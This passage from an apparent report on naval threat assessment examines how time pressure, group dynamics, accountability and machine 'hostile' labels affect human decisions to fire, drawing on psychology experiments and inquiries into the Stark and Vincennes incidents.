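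Hua and colleagues cite research in which statistically combining separate human and machine judgments of faces was more accurate than using either alone. A ship could get this benefit without much delay by having one person judge the track with the label hidden while another prepares to respond. That takes an extra person, and the benefit shrinks if the operator and the classifier use the same radar.

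A display could show its confidence by replacing "hostile" with "28 per cent likely to be hostile". This is the quickest remedy, because reading a number takes a second or two, but the figure has to reflect how rare attackers are in that place at that time. The West Point cadets responded to how well the adviser had been tested, which suggests that some users would make good use of the figure. But the people matching faces knew their system's exact accuracy and still performed worse than the system would have done alone. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

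A display could put the strongest evidence against the label beside it, such as the weather-radar signal. None of these experiments tried this. It might not be enough, because many of the students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment opened the reading that refuted the diagnosis but failed to take it in. Asking the supervisor to enter the altitude, or to state which reading would rule out an attack, might make inattentive checking harder. Each reading in the students' simulation stayed open for ten seconds, so four full looks would have taken 40 seconds. There is time for that early in a five-minute approach, but it is hard to fit in if a dozen tracks need checking.

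Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive AI advice, or showing the advice only when they ask for it. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals. A pause also achieves little if the supervisor has no new information to examine. In the example, the aircraft covers 3.5 nautical miles in 30 seconds. If a 30-second pause began when the aircraft was 60 miles away, more than four minutes would remain afterward before it came within missile range. If the pause began at 26 miles, the aircraft would come within missile range before the pause ended. Any lock on the firing controls would therefore have to get shorter as the aircraft approached, and the supervisor would need a way to override it.

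## Experiments on teams: deferring to the first voiced interpretation

A second opinion on a "hostile" label is most useful when the person giving it has not heard anyone else's. This is hard to arrange in a control room, where the rest of the crew hears the first speaker's interpretation before giving their own. They may accept it because they want the question settled or because the speaker outranks them. They may also accept it without any bias, because the speaker is probably right.

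### How honest agreement can mislead

Suppose a radar operator, an IFF operator and a radio operator each have one private cue about the aircraft. Each cue is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and attackers and airliners are equally common. The operators speak in turn. Each says "hostile" or "harmless", whichever is more likely given their own cue and what they have heard. If the two are equally likely, they go with their own cue.

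The radar operator's cue suggests an attack, so he says "hostile". The IFF operator also says "hostile". If her cue had suggested an airliner, the two cues would have cancelled out and she would have said "harmless", so everyone can infer that her cue agrees with his, and the chance of an attack rises to 84 per cent. The radio operator's cue suggests an airliner, but this lowers the chance only to 70 per cent, so he should say "hostile" too. He would have said the same if his cue had suggested an attack, so the supervisor learns nothing from his answer. Anyone speaking after him would be in the same position.

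Economists call this an information cascade. It would still happen if the IFF operator settled ties by tossing a coin. Her agreement would then be weaker evidence, but the radio operator should put the chance of an attack at 57 per cent and so still repeat the answer.

Suppose a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time replaces the radar operator, and everyone can see its label. A contrary cue lowers the chance of an attack only to 79 per cent, so even the first person to speak should repeat the label. The next person learns nothing from that answer and should repeat the label too. The supervisor may therefore never hear that both operators' cues suggested an airliner.

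| How the supervisor judges three "hostile" answers | Three operators, the last with a contrary cue | Machine label, then two operators with contrary cues |
|---|---|---|
| Treats all three as independent | 93% | 98% |
| Allows for the repetition | 84% | 90% |
| Learns the cues themselves | 70% | 62% |

These differences can change the decision. In the earlier example of waiting for a weather-radar signal, with both errors equally bad and a 25 per cent chance of a strike during the wait, firing at once was the better choice only if the probability that the contact was hostile exceeded 71 per cent. A supervisor who knew only that the machine and both operators had classified the contact as hostile would fire, but one who also knew what the operators had seen would wait.

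In a small crew, the cascade does more harm to the supervisor's confidence than to the accuracy of the answer. The last of the three operators is right 78 per cent of the time, the same as a majority vote based on their private cues. With seven operators, the last speaker is right 83 per cent of the time and the majority vote 87 per cent.

The example also depends on attackers being common. If only 2 per cent of tracks are hostile, about 28 per cent of the "hostile" labels from the classifier in the previous section are correct. An operator whose own cue also suggested an attack should put the chance that the track is hostile at just under half, so careful operators would not repeat the label. Operators who forgot how rare attackers are would repeat it, and the supervisor would take a shared mistake for confirmation.

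### Dissent near a deadline

Besides a cascade, closure theory predicts that people with a strong need for closure will want the group to agree and will resent anyone who prevents it, because disagreement keeps a question open. Kruglanski reports that in the 1993 mock-jury experiment, noise made jurors more eager to agree with their partner, whether or not they already had a firm view.

In 1991, Kruglanski and Webster tested how groups treat a dissenter. Groups of Israeli scouts had to hold their annual working camp at either a comfortable kibbutz with swimming pools or a struggling desert settlement with hardly any amenities, and had to choose between them. The idealistic scouts overwhelmingly preferred the desert. In each group, the researchers recruited one member of average popularity to argue for either the desert or the kibbutz, and measured how the others' opinion of that member changed.

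Some of these members spoke early in the discussion, and others spoke near the deadline. A third set spoke just as late, but the researchers had already postponed the deadline, so as much time remained as when the early speakers spoke. Members who argued for the desert were rated about the same whenever they spoke. Members who argued for the kibbutz lost no significant standing if they spoke early, but they lost a good deal if they spoke late, and the most if the deadline was close.

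Postponing the deadline separates the effect of dissenting late from the effect of time pressure. Late dissenters lost standing even when plenty of time remained, perhaps because the group had already begun to agree. They lost more when the deadline was near, which is better evidence for the theory because the two sets of late dissenters spoke at the same point in the discussion and differed only in how much time remained.

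Kruglanski and Webster then used noise instead of a deadline. Groups of University of Maryland students who favoured drug tests for athletes discussed a case with two of the researchers' assistants, one of whom argued against testing. The students rated this dissenter lower in a noisy room than in a quiet one. In a further experiment, noise lowered his ratings when the group had to reach a unanimous decision, but not when a majority was enough and he could not prevent a decision. Noise had therefore not simply made the students irritable.

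These experiments measured what people thought of the dissenter, not whether they considered the argument. The scouts were choosing according to their values, whereas an operator who disputes a "hostile" label may have seen something the others have not. A warship also does not need unanimity to fire. If the majority-rule result applies, a supervisor who can overrule an objector has less reason to resent the objection, but can also ignore it.

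### When a few people do most of the talking

De Grada, Kruglanski and colleagues (1999), in *Motivated cognition and group interaction*, examined pressure to conform in ten groups of four students. The students played managers dividing a cash prize among deserving employees. Five groups were made up of people who had scored high on the Need for Closure Scale, and five of people who had scored low. Members of the high-scoring groups reported more pressure to conform, and observers who watched on video without knowing the groups' scores also saw more of it. Some members of these groups also kept speaking through interruptions much more than others did.

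This comparison was between kinds of people, with only five groups of each. In a separate experiment with 24 groups of four, the researchers used a deadline to put 12 of the groups under time pressure halfway through. Those groups talked for another 20 minutes on average, compared with 36 minutes for the rest. A larger share of their remarks was about the task and a smaller share was friendly, which is not a fault in a crew with five minutes to identify an aircraft.

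*Autocracy bias in informal groups under need for closure* (Pierro, Mannetti and colleagues, 2003) reports evidence that a deadline concentrates influence in a few members. The researchers first compared 12 groups of four, half made up of people who scored high on need for closure and half of people who scored low. In the high-scoring groups, members whom observers rated as authoritarian, assertive, dogmatic and egocentric controlled the conversation more often. In a second experiment, time pressure made participation less equal and gave a few members more central positions and more prestige. The others thought these members had more influence over the decision.

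If the dominant member also speaks first, that person's interpretation could easily become the team's, but Pierro and colleagues did not report who spoke first. Unequal speaking time is not always harmful. *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution* (Bowman, 2002) cites a 1981 experiment by Isenberg in which time pressure made speaking time less equal but did not affect how efficiently groups decided.

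An early interpretation can also outlast the people who introduced it. In an experiment by Livi that Kruglanski describes, groups of three answered marketing questions about a new computer program, such as how much to spend on advertising. Two of the original members were assistants who gave low figures. After each round, a newcomer replaced one member, first the assistants and then the earliest real participants, for eight rounds in all. The low figures lasted longer in noisy rooms than in quiet ones. A new watch crew on a ship may therefore not take a fresh view of a track if they hear the old crew's interpretation before looking at the evidence.

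*Groups as epistemic providers* (2006) combines pressure to agree, rejection of dissenters, autocratic leadership and resistance to change into a single pattern called "group-centrism". This pattern suggests that on a ship, the supervisor will stop listening and the crew will stop objecting as the deadline approaches. An experiment with US Navy personnel supports only one of these two predictions.

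### Stress makes leaders listen too

In *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, Driskell and Salas (1991) tested 78 men at a Navy technical school. Each man viewed 25 pairs of checkerboard patterns and judged which pattern in each pair contained more white. He gave an answer, saw his partner's and then made a final choice. The partner was an actor on videotape, introduced as either a lieutenant, who outranked the participant, or a seaman, who ranked below him. The researchers arranged for the partner to disagree most of the time.

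To create stress, they told some of the men that tear gas would enter the room during the task, as in a drill the men knew and disliked, and that only their own final answers would count as the team's score. No gas was released. When the partner disagreed, the men kept their own answers this often:

| Participant's rank | No stress | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than his partner's | 73% | 60% |
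| Lower than his partner's | 57% | 41% |

Under stress, the lower-ranking men deferred more, as the autocratic view predicts. But the higher-ranking men also gave way more often, in about 40 per cent of disagreements instead of 27, and stress affected both ranks about equally. Driskell and Salas cite Torrance's earlier work on military teams, in which leaders under stress also sought other people's judgments more.

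This result counts against the idea that pressure makes leaders autocratic, but not necessarily against closure theory. The two patterns contained almost the same amount of white, so nobody could form a well-founded view. Closure theory predicts that someone who wants an answer and has none will seize on whatever a partner offers, regardless of rank. The men may also have wanted to share the blame, since the researchers had made each of them solely responsible for the score. There was no deadline, so the experiment cannot show whether time pressure has the same effect as fear.

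Driskell and Salas regard a leader's greater openness as generally good, but it can be dangerous if the first opinion offered is wrong. A stressed supervisor may accept a junior operator's early judgment of "hostile", and other juniors may then defer to the supervisor's apparent agreement. The men threatened with tear gas also saw their partner's answer every time, whereas in a control room somebody has to decide to speak. In a 1971 flight-simulator study that Driskell and Salas cite, captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach, and a quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take over. The Navy's inquiry into the USS Gettysburg, which shot down a US fighter in 2024, likewise identified a lack of "forceful backup".

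In later, less encouraging work by the same group, *Does Stress Lead To A Loss Of Team Perspective?* (Driskell, Salas and Johnston, 1999) found that stress made people think less about the team and more about themselves, and that this shift accounted for much of the drop in team performance. Ellis (2003) found that stress also made teams worse at passing information to the right member and getting it back when needed. Under stress, a crew may therefore be less likely to provide information even when its supervisor is more willing to accept it.

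### Facts that only one person knows

Suppose that all three operators know that the aircraft is fast, heading for the ship and not answering IFF. Each also knows something the others don't: one has seen it climb, another has detected its weather radar, and the third knows that an airliner is due. Each has more reasons to say "hostile" than "harmless", although together they have good evidence of an airliner. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because people can find the best answer only by combining what each of them knows.

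Groups tend to talk about what everyone already knows. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found this in groups of three deciding which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. However, only the amount of unshared information the groups discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

Bowman tested the effect of time pressure by asking 354 students, in 118 groups of three, to choose the better of two invented cholesterol drugs. Together, the members' information sheets listed 12 advantages and nine problems for the better drug, and the reverse for the worse one. But each member's sheet listed only four advantages and seven problems for the better drug, and 87 per cent of members preferred the worse one before the discussion.

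All groups could win a cash prize for the right answer. Bowman told half of them that only the fastest correct groups would qualify, and gave them a stopwatch. The hurried groups talked for less than four minutes on average, and the others for about 12 minutes. Some groups had to talk from memory, some kept their sheets, and some received sheets that underlined the facts only they had.

| Information during the discussion | Correct choice, hurried | Correct choice, unhurried |
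|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 19% | 20% |
| Sheets | 23% | 45% |
| Sheets with unshared facts underlined | 43% | 71% |

Overall, 16 of the 60 hurried groups chose correctly, compared with 26 of the 58 others. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference within each row was not. Hurried members also said they had concentrated more on facts everyone knew. *Time Pressure Affects Process and Performance in Hidden-Profile Groups* (2012), the published version of the study, reports that groups with sheets discussed more unshared than shared information, and that this reversal of the usual bias was stronger without time pressure.

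The prize gave hurried groups a good reason to accept some loss of accuracy, so not all of their mistakes were premature commitments. Time made almost no difference to the groups that relied on memory, probably because they could not use facts they had forgotten. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* explains that forgetting does more harm to unshared facts than to shared ones, because colleagues can correct a mistake about a fact only if they have seen it too.

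Unlike Bowman, Kelly and Karau (1999) had found a weak tendency for time pressure to help groups that strongly preferred the wrong drug. Bowman suspects that their method was at fault, because they created little time pressure and asked the hurried groups to imagine reporting to the company's president, which may have made those groups more careful. Karau, in *Group interaction and group decision-making*, let groups keep their sheets and found that time pressure harmed decisions only when members began with a strong shared preference for the wrong drug. This agrees with Bowman's result, and a strong shared preference is the more worrying case for a crew that has just seen the same label.

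Kruglanski describes a 1993 experiment in which Webster used alcohol instead of a deadline. Groups of three chose among candidates for a student office. The more alcohol they had drunk, the fewer unshared facts they mentioned and the less often they chose the best candidate. These differences disappeared when members expected to explain their decision, so the alcohol had not simply left them unable to do the task.

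### Breaking the sequence

The cascade would not start if the three operators recorded their judgments before hearing one another or seeing the label. The supervisor would then learn that two cues suggested an attack and one an airliner, and would put the chance of an attack at 70 per cent instead of 93. The operators could record their judgments by pressing buttons at the same moment, which might take only seconds. *Is a meeting worth the time* (Medvec, Berger and colleagues) recommends that executives collect information privately during a meeting to bring out unshared and contrary facts, but this is management advice, not a trial with a crew. Anonymity may not be enough by itself. *The Eyes Have It* (McLeod, Baron and colleagues, 1997) compared face-to-face groups with groups that used computers, some of them anonymously, and its results challenged the claim that such systems improve group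 decisions.

A crew could also name one member to argue against the leading interpretation. Near a deadline, this might spare the objector some of the resentment that the scouts showed, since the objector would only be doing a job. Valacich and Schwenk say in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that earlier research found better group performance with an appointed critic than with approaches that relied on experts and avoided conflict, though much of that research used business students. But a critic who always says "harmless" gives the supervisor no evidence about the aircraft, so the job has to include finding facts, such as the weather-radar signal.

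The simplest change is to have each operator report the strongest contrary cue along with their conclusion. The radio operator in the example would say "hostile, but my own cue suggests an airliner". The closest tests of this are the drug experiments, in which the unshared facts mostly contradicted the group's preference. Bowman's hurried groups, given sheets with those facts underlined, did about as well as unhurried groups given ordinary sheets. Karau also found that groups made better decisions when unshared facts were labelled.

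In both experiments, students had the facts on paper and did not have to notice them on a changing display. The nearest equivalent in command teams is critical-thinking training for naval officers, but it teaches several habits at once, so its results cannot isolate the effect of reporting contrary evidence.

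## Experiments on accountability: does having to answer for a decision slow it?

In Webster's experiment on drinking and group decisions, alcohol did no measurable harm to groups that expected to explain their choice. The same expectation, which psychologists call accountability, might keep a hurried supervisor from settling on the first label, but psychologists disagree about its effects.

In need-for-closure theory, accountability raises the fear of error, so people should examine the evidence for longer and hold their first answer less firmly. The rival view is that people mainly want to avoid blame, so they choose the answer that is easiest to defend, which may be the one they have already announced, the one their superiors favour or the one the machine displays.

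### Evidence for more open minds

Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996), in *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, compared students who had just taken a long final exam with students who had not. The tired students showed a stronger primacy effect when forming an impression of someone. The difference disappeared when students had to answer for their impressions.

The researchers attribute both effects to changes in the need for closure, but they also consider whether the examination had used up the students' mental capacity. Some capacity must have remained, because the prospect of being questioned still helped. But accountability may simply have made the students try harder, however they felt about uncertainty.

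*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) describes a similar finding from 1983, when Philip Tetlock ran a study using evidence from a legal case. People who expected to justify their views paid more attention to all the evidence and revised their first impressions when later facts contradicted them. They also remembered the evidence better, which suggests that they had taken in more of it and were not just moderating their answers to look fair.

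Accountability and high stakes affect overconfidence differently. In Tetlock and Kim's *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (1987), participants saw how real people had answered 16 items of a personality test and had to predict more about them. Accountability reduced their overconfidence. Tetlock and colleagues contrast this with a separate finding that making a judgment task more important increases overconfidence. A supervisor who knows that lives depend on a decision may therefore be less careful than one who expects to explain it.

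### Conforming, thinking harder and digging in

In the 1989 experiment, Tetlock and colleagues tested when accountability makes people more open-minded and when it makes them less so. They asked 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and the death penalty. Some answered anonymously. The others expected to justify their opinions in a recorded conversation with a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they did not know.

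Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half did so afterwards. Trained scorers rated the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant the writer saw only one side of the issue, and 3 meant the writer saw at least two sides but did not connect them.

| Whom participants expected to face | Complexity, thoughts written before taking a position | Complexity, thoughts written after |
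|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Accountability made people's thinking clearly more complex only when they had not yet taken a position and did not know the listener's views. People who knew the listener's views shifted their own towards them. On a seven-point scale of liberalism, those who answered anonymously averaged 4.8, those who expected a liberal listener 5.5, and those who expected a conservative one 4.4. Once people had taken a position, accountability made their thinking simpler, as they looked for reasons they were right.

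All the accountable participants knew from the start that they would have to justify themselves, but this did not stop them from sticking to their positions. A ship's captain always knows that an inquiry may follow. It may matter more whether he has already told his crew and superiors that the aircraft is hostile.

The evidence has several weaknesses. People who wrote their thoughts afterwards may have considered both sides before taking a position and then left one side out. The political questions had no correct answer, so greater complexity does not prove better judgment. Even the highest average score was only about halfway between seeing one side and seeing two.

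In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, decision-makers put the most money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising professionals in a simulated meeting, found that accountability could lead them to emphasise information that suited the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

### Answering for the method or the result

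Under process accountability, people expect to explain how they decided, whereas under outcome accountability they are judged only by the result. Supporters of process accountability argue that it is unfair to punish people for bad luck, while supporters of outcome accountability argue that good procedure can become an empty ritual.

In 1996 Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found that process accountability produced better-calibrated probability judgments. Well-calibrated people are right about 70 per cent of the time when they say they are 70 per cent sure. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) describe the proposed explanation in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*. Being judged by results may create so much stress that thinking becomes rigid, while people who answer for their method know they are safe if they can defend it.

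Patil and colleagues also identify two problems with the comparison. In most such experiments, people under process accountability did not know which methods their evaluators preferred, so they had reason to think broadly. A naval officer has written procedures and may just follow them, including any that are defective. The experimenters also tended to promise these participants an interview, which may have felt respectful, but offered only a bonus to some of those judged by results, including the ones in Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's study. The difference may therefore partly reflect how people felt the experimenters were treating them.

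The advantage also depends on the task. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found across three studies that process accountability improved judgment when people could consider each cue separately, but not when the meaning of one cue depended on others. Threat assessment is often the harder, second kind of task, since an aircraft's descent means one thing near an airport and another on a course towards a warship. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports no benefit, as its title indicates.

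### Does accountability make people check the machine?

In the best-known experiment on accountability and automation bias, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave participants a simulated flight task with an imperfect automatic aid. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, reports that those who had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors of both omission and commission.

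This may not conflict with the case for process accountability, even though accuracy is a result, because people may largely control their accuracy in such a task. Skitka, in *Automation*, describes a closely related experiment in which 80 students, half of them with an aid, had to respond to 100 events. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right, so a careful check would always reveal the aid's mistakes. A supervisor judging a pilot's intentions, however, can check everything and still be wrong.

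In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Students with the aid also missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Overall, though, the aid raised the number of correct responses from 84 to 89 out of 100. Skitka did not vary accountability in this experiment.

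Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised displays fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Professional pilots also answer for their flying every day, so having to answer to an experimenter as well may have added little.

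Wilkins found only two published experiments on accountability and automation. In his own experiment, 40 people played a computer game alongside an automated partner. Expecting an interview changed how many resources they shared, even with no authority figure in the room. However, he told the comparison group that he was not collecting data, which may have made them take the game less seriously.

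### The conditions for a benefit

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a wide range of experiments on accountability. According to Wilkins's summary of its conclusion, accountability helps most when people learn of it before deciding and do not know the audience's views. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added that people must also respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. He said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

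Even under favourable conditions, accountability may not prevent a premature judgment if the evidence looks convincing. Corneille, Leyens and colleagues (1999), in *Judgeability Concerns*, asked people to judge the true opinion of a student who had been required to argue one side of an issue. Accountability alone stopped participants from inferring that he believed what he had to write, but only when they had not seen his essay. A screen full of readings could similarly make a supervisor feel well enough informed to defend a judgment that the readings do not support.

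Accountability can also make people more easily distracted by cues that reveal little, according to research cited in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011). Hall (2015) cites a study that linked accountability to more age stereotyping, whereas Kruglanski and Freund's trainee teachers showed less ethnic stereotyping when held accountable.

A warship's supervisor works under few of the conditions in which accountability helps. He usually knows which mistake his superiors fear most, he may have to announce a judgment early so that others can prepare, and an inquiry will start from the result. He also has little time, and the trainees' bias disappeared only when they had both a reason to be careful and time to act on it.

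These experiments mostly measured bias, complexity or accuracy, so it remains unclear whether accountability slows a decision in an emergency. Patil and colleagues cite an experiment in which process accountability led to a more thorough search for information, which would normally take longer. But a supervisor who adopts the most defensible answer could decide faster than one who doesn't expect to be questioned.

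### Police officers and soldiers

No experiment seems to have varied whether police officers or soldiers expected to answer for a decision to shoot. The closest studies used realistic simulators to examine race. In *The Reverse Racism Effect*, James, James and Vila (2016) tested 80 patrol officers. The officers were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white suspects, and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white suspects.

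Officers may have expected harsher scrutiny for shooting a Black suspect and therefore demanded more evidence. That would support the idea that accountability slows the use of force, but the researchers did not vary the scrutiny officers expected, so other explanations remain possible.

A larger study, *Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator*, suggests the opposite about race. The 659 Milwaukee officers tested were more likely to mistakenly shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones, but only when the suspects were not antagonistic. In the researchers' model, the difference came from how officers accumulated evidence, not from an initial readiness to shoot. Neither study can settle whether fear of scrutiny restrains officers, but if it does, it did not prevent this bias.

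### Did the Stark's punishment make later captains quicker to fire?

After an Iraqi jet hit the USS Stark with two missiles in May 1987, killing 37 sailors, the captain's career ended. Fourteen months later the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. Some people connect the two events, arguing that the Navy had taught its commanders to see holding fire as the mistake to avoid.

Commanders had reason to draw that lesson. Within days of the attack, Summers (1987), a military writer who defended the crew, complained that experts and members of Congress were questioning the captain's courage and competence because he had not fired. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, a Navy review recommended courts-martial for the captain, Glenn Brindel, and his weapons officer. Both received reprimands instead and left the Navy. Brindel had not held his rank long enough to retire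 as a captain, which reduced his expected pension by about $100,000.

However, the charge was dereliction of duty over the ship's readiness. The crew had detected the jet but had not turned the ship to give its last-ditch defensive gun a clear shot. A commander who read the charge closely would have learned to prepare earlier without necessarily firing earlier, while one who knew only the headlines might have learned to shoot.

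There is little evidence that the punishment changed anyone's decision. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed the Stark among several incidents that formed the background to the shootdown. He was describing how dangerous the waters were, and that danger alone could have made captains quicker to fire. The 37 deaths on the Stark would have been a powerful warning even if the Navy had punished nobody.

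Another captain who had the same warning reached the opposite judgment. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* reports that David Carlson, commanding the USS Sides about 18 miles away, judged that the same aircraft was no threat because it was climbing, slow and emitting no radar signals. His judgment shows that the Stark's example did not compel captains to fire. It is weaker evidence that the example had no influence, because Carlson's ship was not fighting gunboats at the time and he gave his account later, as a critic of the Vincennes's captain, Will Rogers.

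How Rogers was treated afterward could not have influenced his decision, but it may have influenced other captains. The Pentagon cleared him, and the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes the Pentagon's finding that he "did what his nation expected of him". A commentary in Stars and Stripes (1988) contrasted this with the Navy's tradition of holding captains strictly responsible for their crews' errors. Anyone comparing the two cases could conclude that a captain's career would suffer more from failing to stop an attacker than from shooting down an airliner and killing 290 people.

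To test the argument, researchers would need records of how close captains let unidentified aircraft come in three periods: before the attack on the Stark, between the attack and the punishment, and after the punishment. A change after the attack would suggest fear of another missile, while a further change after the punishment would suggest fear of blame. Without such records, the argument is plausible but unproven.

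### Blame for waiting and blame for firing

Tetlock and Mellers point out that unless accountability improves people's information or how they use it, it can only change the mix of errors they make. If a navy punishes captains for sparing attackers, they will shoot down more harmless aircraft, but punishing them for wrongful shootings will lead to more lost ships.

The earlier example of waiting for a weather-radar signal shows how strongly blame can distort a choice. In that example, the aircraft has a 60 per cent chance of being hostile, the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, and a hostile aircraft has a 25 per cent chance of striking during the wait.

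| Choice | Chance of being hit or sparing an attacker | Chance of shooting a harmless aircraft | Chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire now | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Wait for the signal, then decide | 19.5% | 8% | 27.5% |
| Hold fire for good | 60% | 0% | 60% |

Waiting is the best choice overall. But a supervisor who expects punishment only for hesitating protects himself best by firing now, and one who expects punishment only for a wrongful shooting protects himself best by never firing. Only a supervisor who expects similar blame for both errors has a personal reason to wait.

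Inquiries make this balance hard to achieve because they usually follow disasters. If the supervisor fires too early and the aircraft proves to be an attacker, few people will ask whether he should have waited, but if he waits sensibly and a missile hits the ship, the delay will look like the cause. Officers can also defend a false alarm by arguing that underestimating an enemy would have been worse, which Tetlock and Mellers call the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence. This is sometimes a good defence, but officers can use it just as well after firing carelessly.

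### A warning in the log

A machine's label could alter this balance even if the supervisor does not believe it. If the system records "hostile" and he holds fire against a real attacker, investigators will find that he ignored a warning. If he fires on an airliner, he can cite the same record in his defence.

Suppose the supervisor thinks only about blame and would normally expect equal blame for either mistake. His firing threshold is then 50 per cent. If a "hostile" label halves the blame for a wrongful shooting and doubles it for sparing an attacker, the threshold falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 2), or 20 per cent. In the earlier example, where attackers were rare, a "hostile" label was right only 28 per cent of the time, so he would fire even though he knew the aircraft was probably harmless. A "harmless" label with the opposite effect on blame would raise the threshold to 80 per cent.

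These numbers are invented, and none of the experiments measured how a recorded label changes the blame people expect. An experimenter could separate this effect from anchoring by telling only some supervisors that reviewers would see the label. If those supervisors fired more often than the others but estimated the threat to be the same, fear of blame would explain the difference better than anchoring would.

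The inquiry into the Vincennes supports both sides. In the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Crowe argued that even without one crewman's mistaken report of a military signal, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile" and the crew would have treated it as a possible threat. In his argument, the default label helped excuse the shot. But Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the investigation blamed the operators for misreading what their equipment showed. An officer who remembers that will not expect to escape blame by relying on a machine's label, especially if the machine's other data contradict it.

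The contents of the log may therefore matter as much as its existence. If the log contains only the system's label, a supervisor can easily defend having followed it. If it also shows the climb, the weather radar and when each appeared, firing without checking them is harder to defend. Reviewers could judge such a log before learning what the aircraft was. They could also review approaches that ended peacefully, so that supervisors would expect questions even when there was no disaster.

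A list of required checks would be less useful. Some students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment followed the machine's diagnosis even after opening every reading that refuted it, and a log would have recorded all their checks as complete. The supervisor could instead state the strongest contrary cue, as the operators could in the earlier crew example. He would need to do so before announcing a decision, because people who have taken a position tend to look for reasons to defend it.

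## Investigations of mistaken shootdowns

After a mistaken shootdown, investigators can often reconstruct what the crew saw, what they told one another and how many seconds they had left. Their reports describe people in real danger, which no experiment can reproduce. The table outlines five cases in which the first label was wrong.

| Case | First label and its source | Main contrary evidence | Time available |
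|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | Routine Iraqi flight, from the crew's experience of such flights | The jet's radar locked on and the jet turned towards the ship | An hour's warning, but two minutes from the turn to the first launch |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | "Unknown assumed enemy", from a standing order, then "F-14", from an operator | The aircraft climbed steadily | Under four minutes |
| Patriot and a British Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile, from the computer | Little that the crew could see | About a minute |
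| Flight 752, 2020 | Hostile target, from an operator with a misaligned radar | The aircraft was climbing | Seconds |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | "Unknown", then cruise missile | The jets were returning to their carrier | Unclear |

### USS Vincennes: a label set by a standing order

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. Its route to Dubai took it towards the ship. A sailor labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as a standing order required for every track that began in Iran, so the label indicated only where the aircraft had come from.

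Investigators for the U.S. Department of Defense compared the crew's testimony with tapes from the ship's Aegis system. Times are in Greenwich time, and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | What the crew did or reported | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | A sailor labels the track "unknown assumed enemy" | 47 miles away at 900 feet |
| 06:50 | The identification supervisor reports a military transponder code and a possible F-14 | 34 miles away at about 6,200 feet, with no military code |
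| 06:51 | An officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge him | 7,000 to 8,500 feet, climbing |
| 06:52 | The captain decides not to fire at 20 miles | About 10,000 feet, climbing |
| 06:53:45 | Around this time, a petty officer begins to report that the aircraft is descending | 11,000 to 12,000 feet, climbing |
| 06:54:05 | The captain turns the firing key | About 12,400 feet, climbing |
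| 06:54:43 | The first missile hits | Eight miles away at 13,500 feet |

The "F-14" report probably came from a mistake with a separate IFF display. The supervisor had to set the distance at which it picked up transponder signals, and he left it set for Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. He saw a code that US intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, but it could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far. He had also checked the airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late.

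The crew trusted one another's reports over correct data on their own screens, which is nearly the reverse of automation bias. Aegis did not misidentify the aircraft, and Admiral Crowe pointed out that the Navy had never advertised it as able to recognise aircraft types.

### "Scenario fulfilment"

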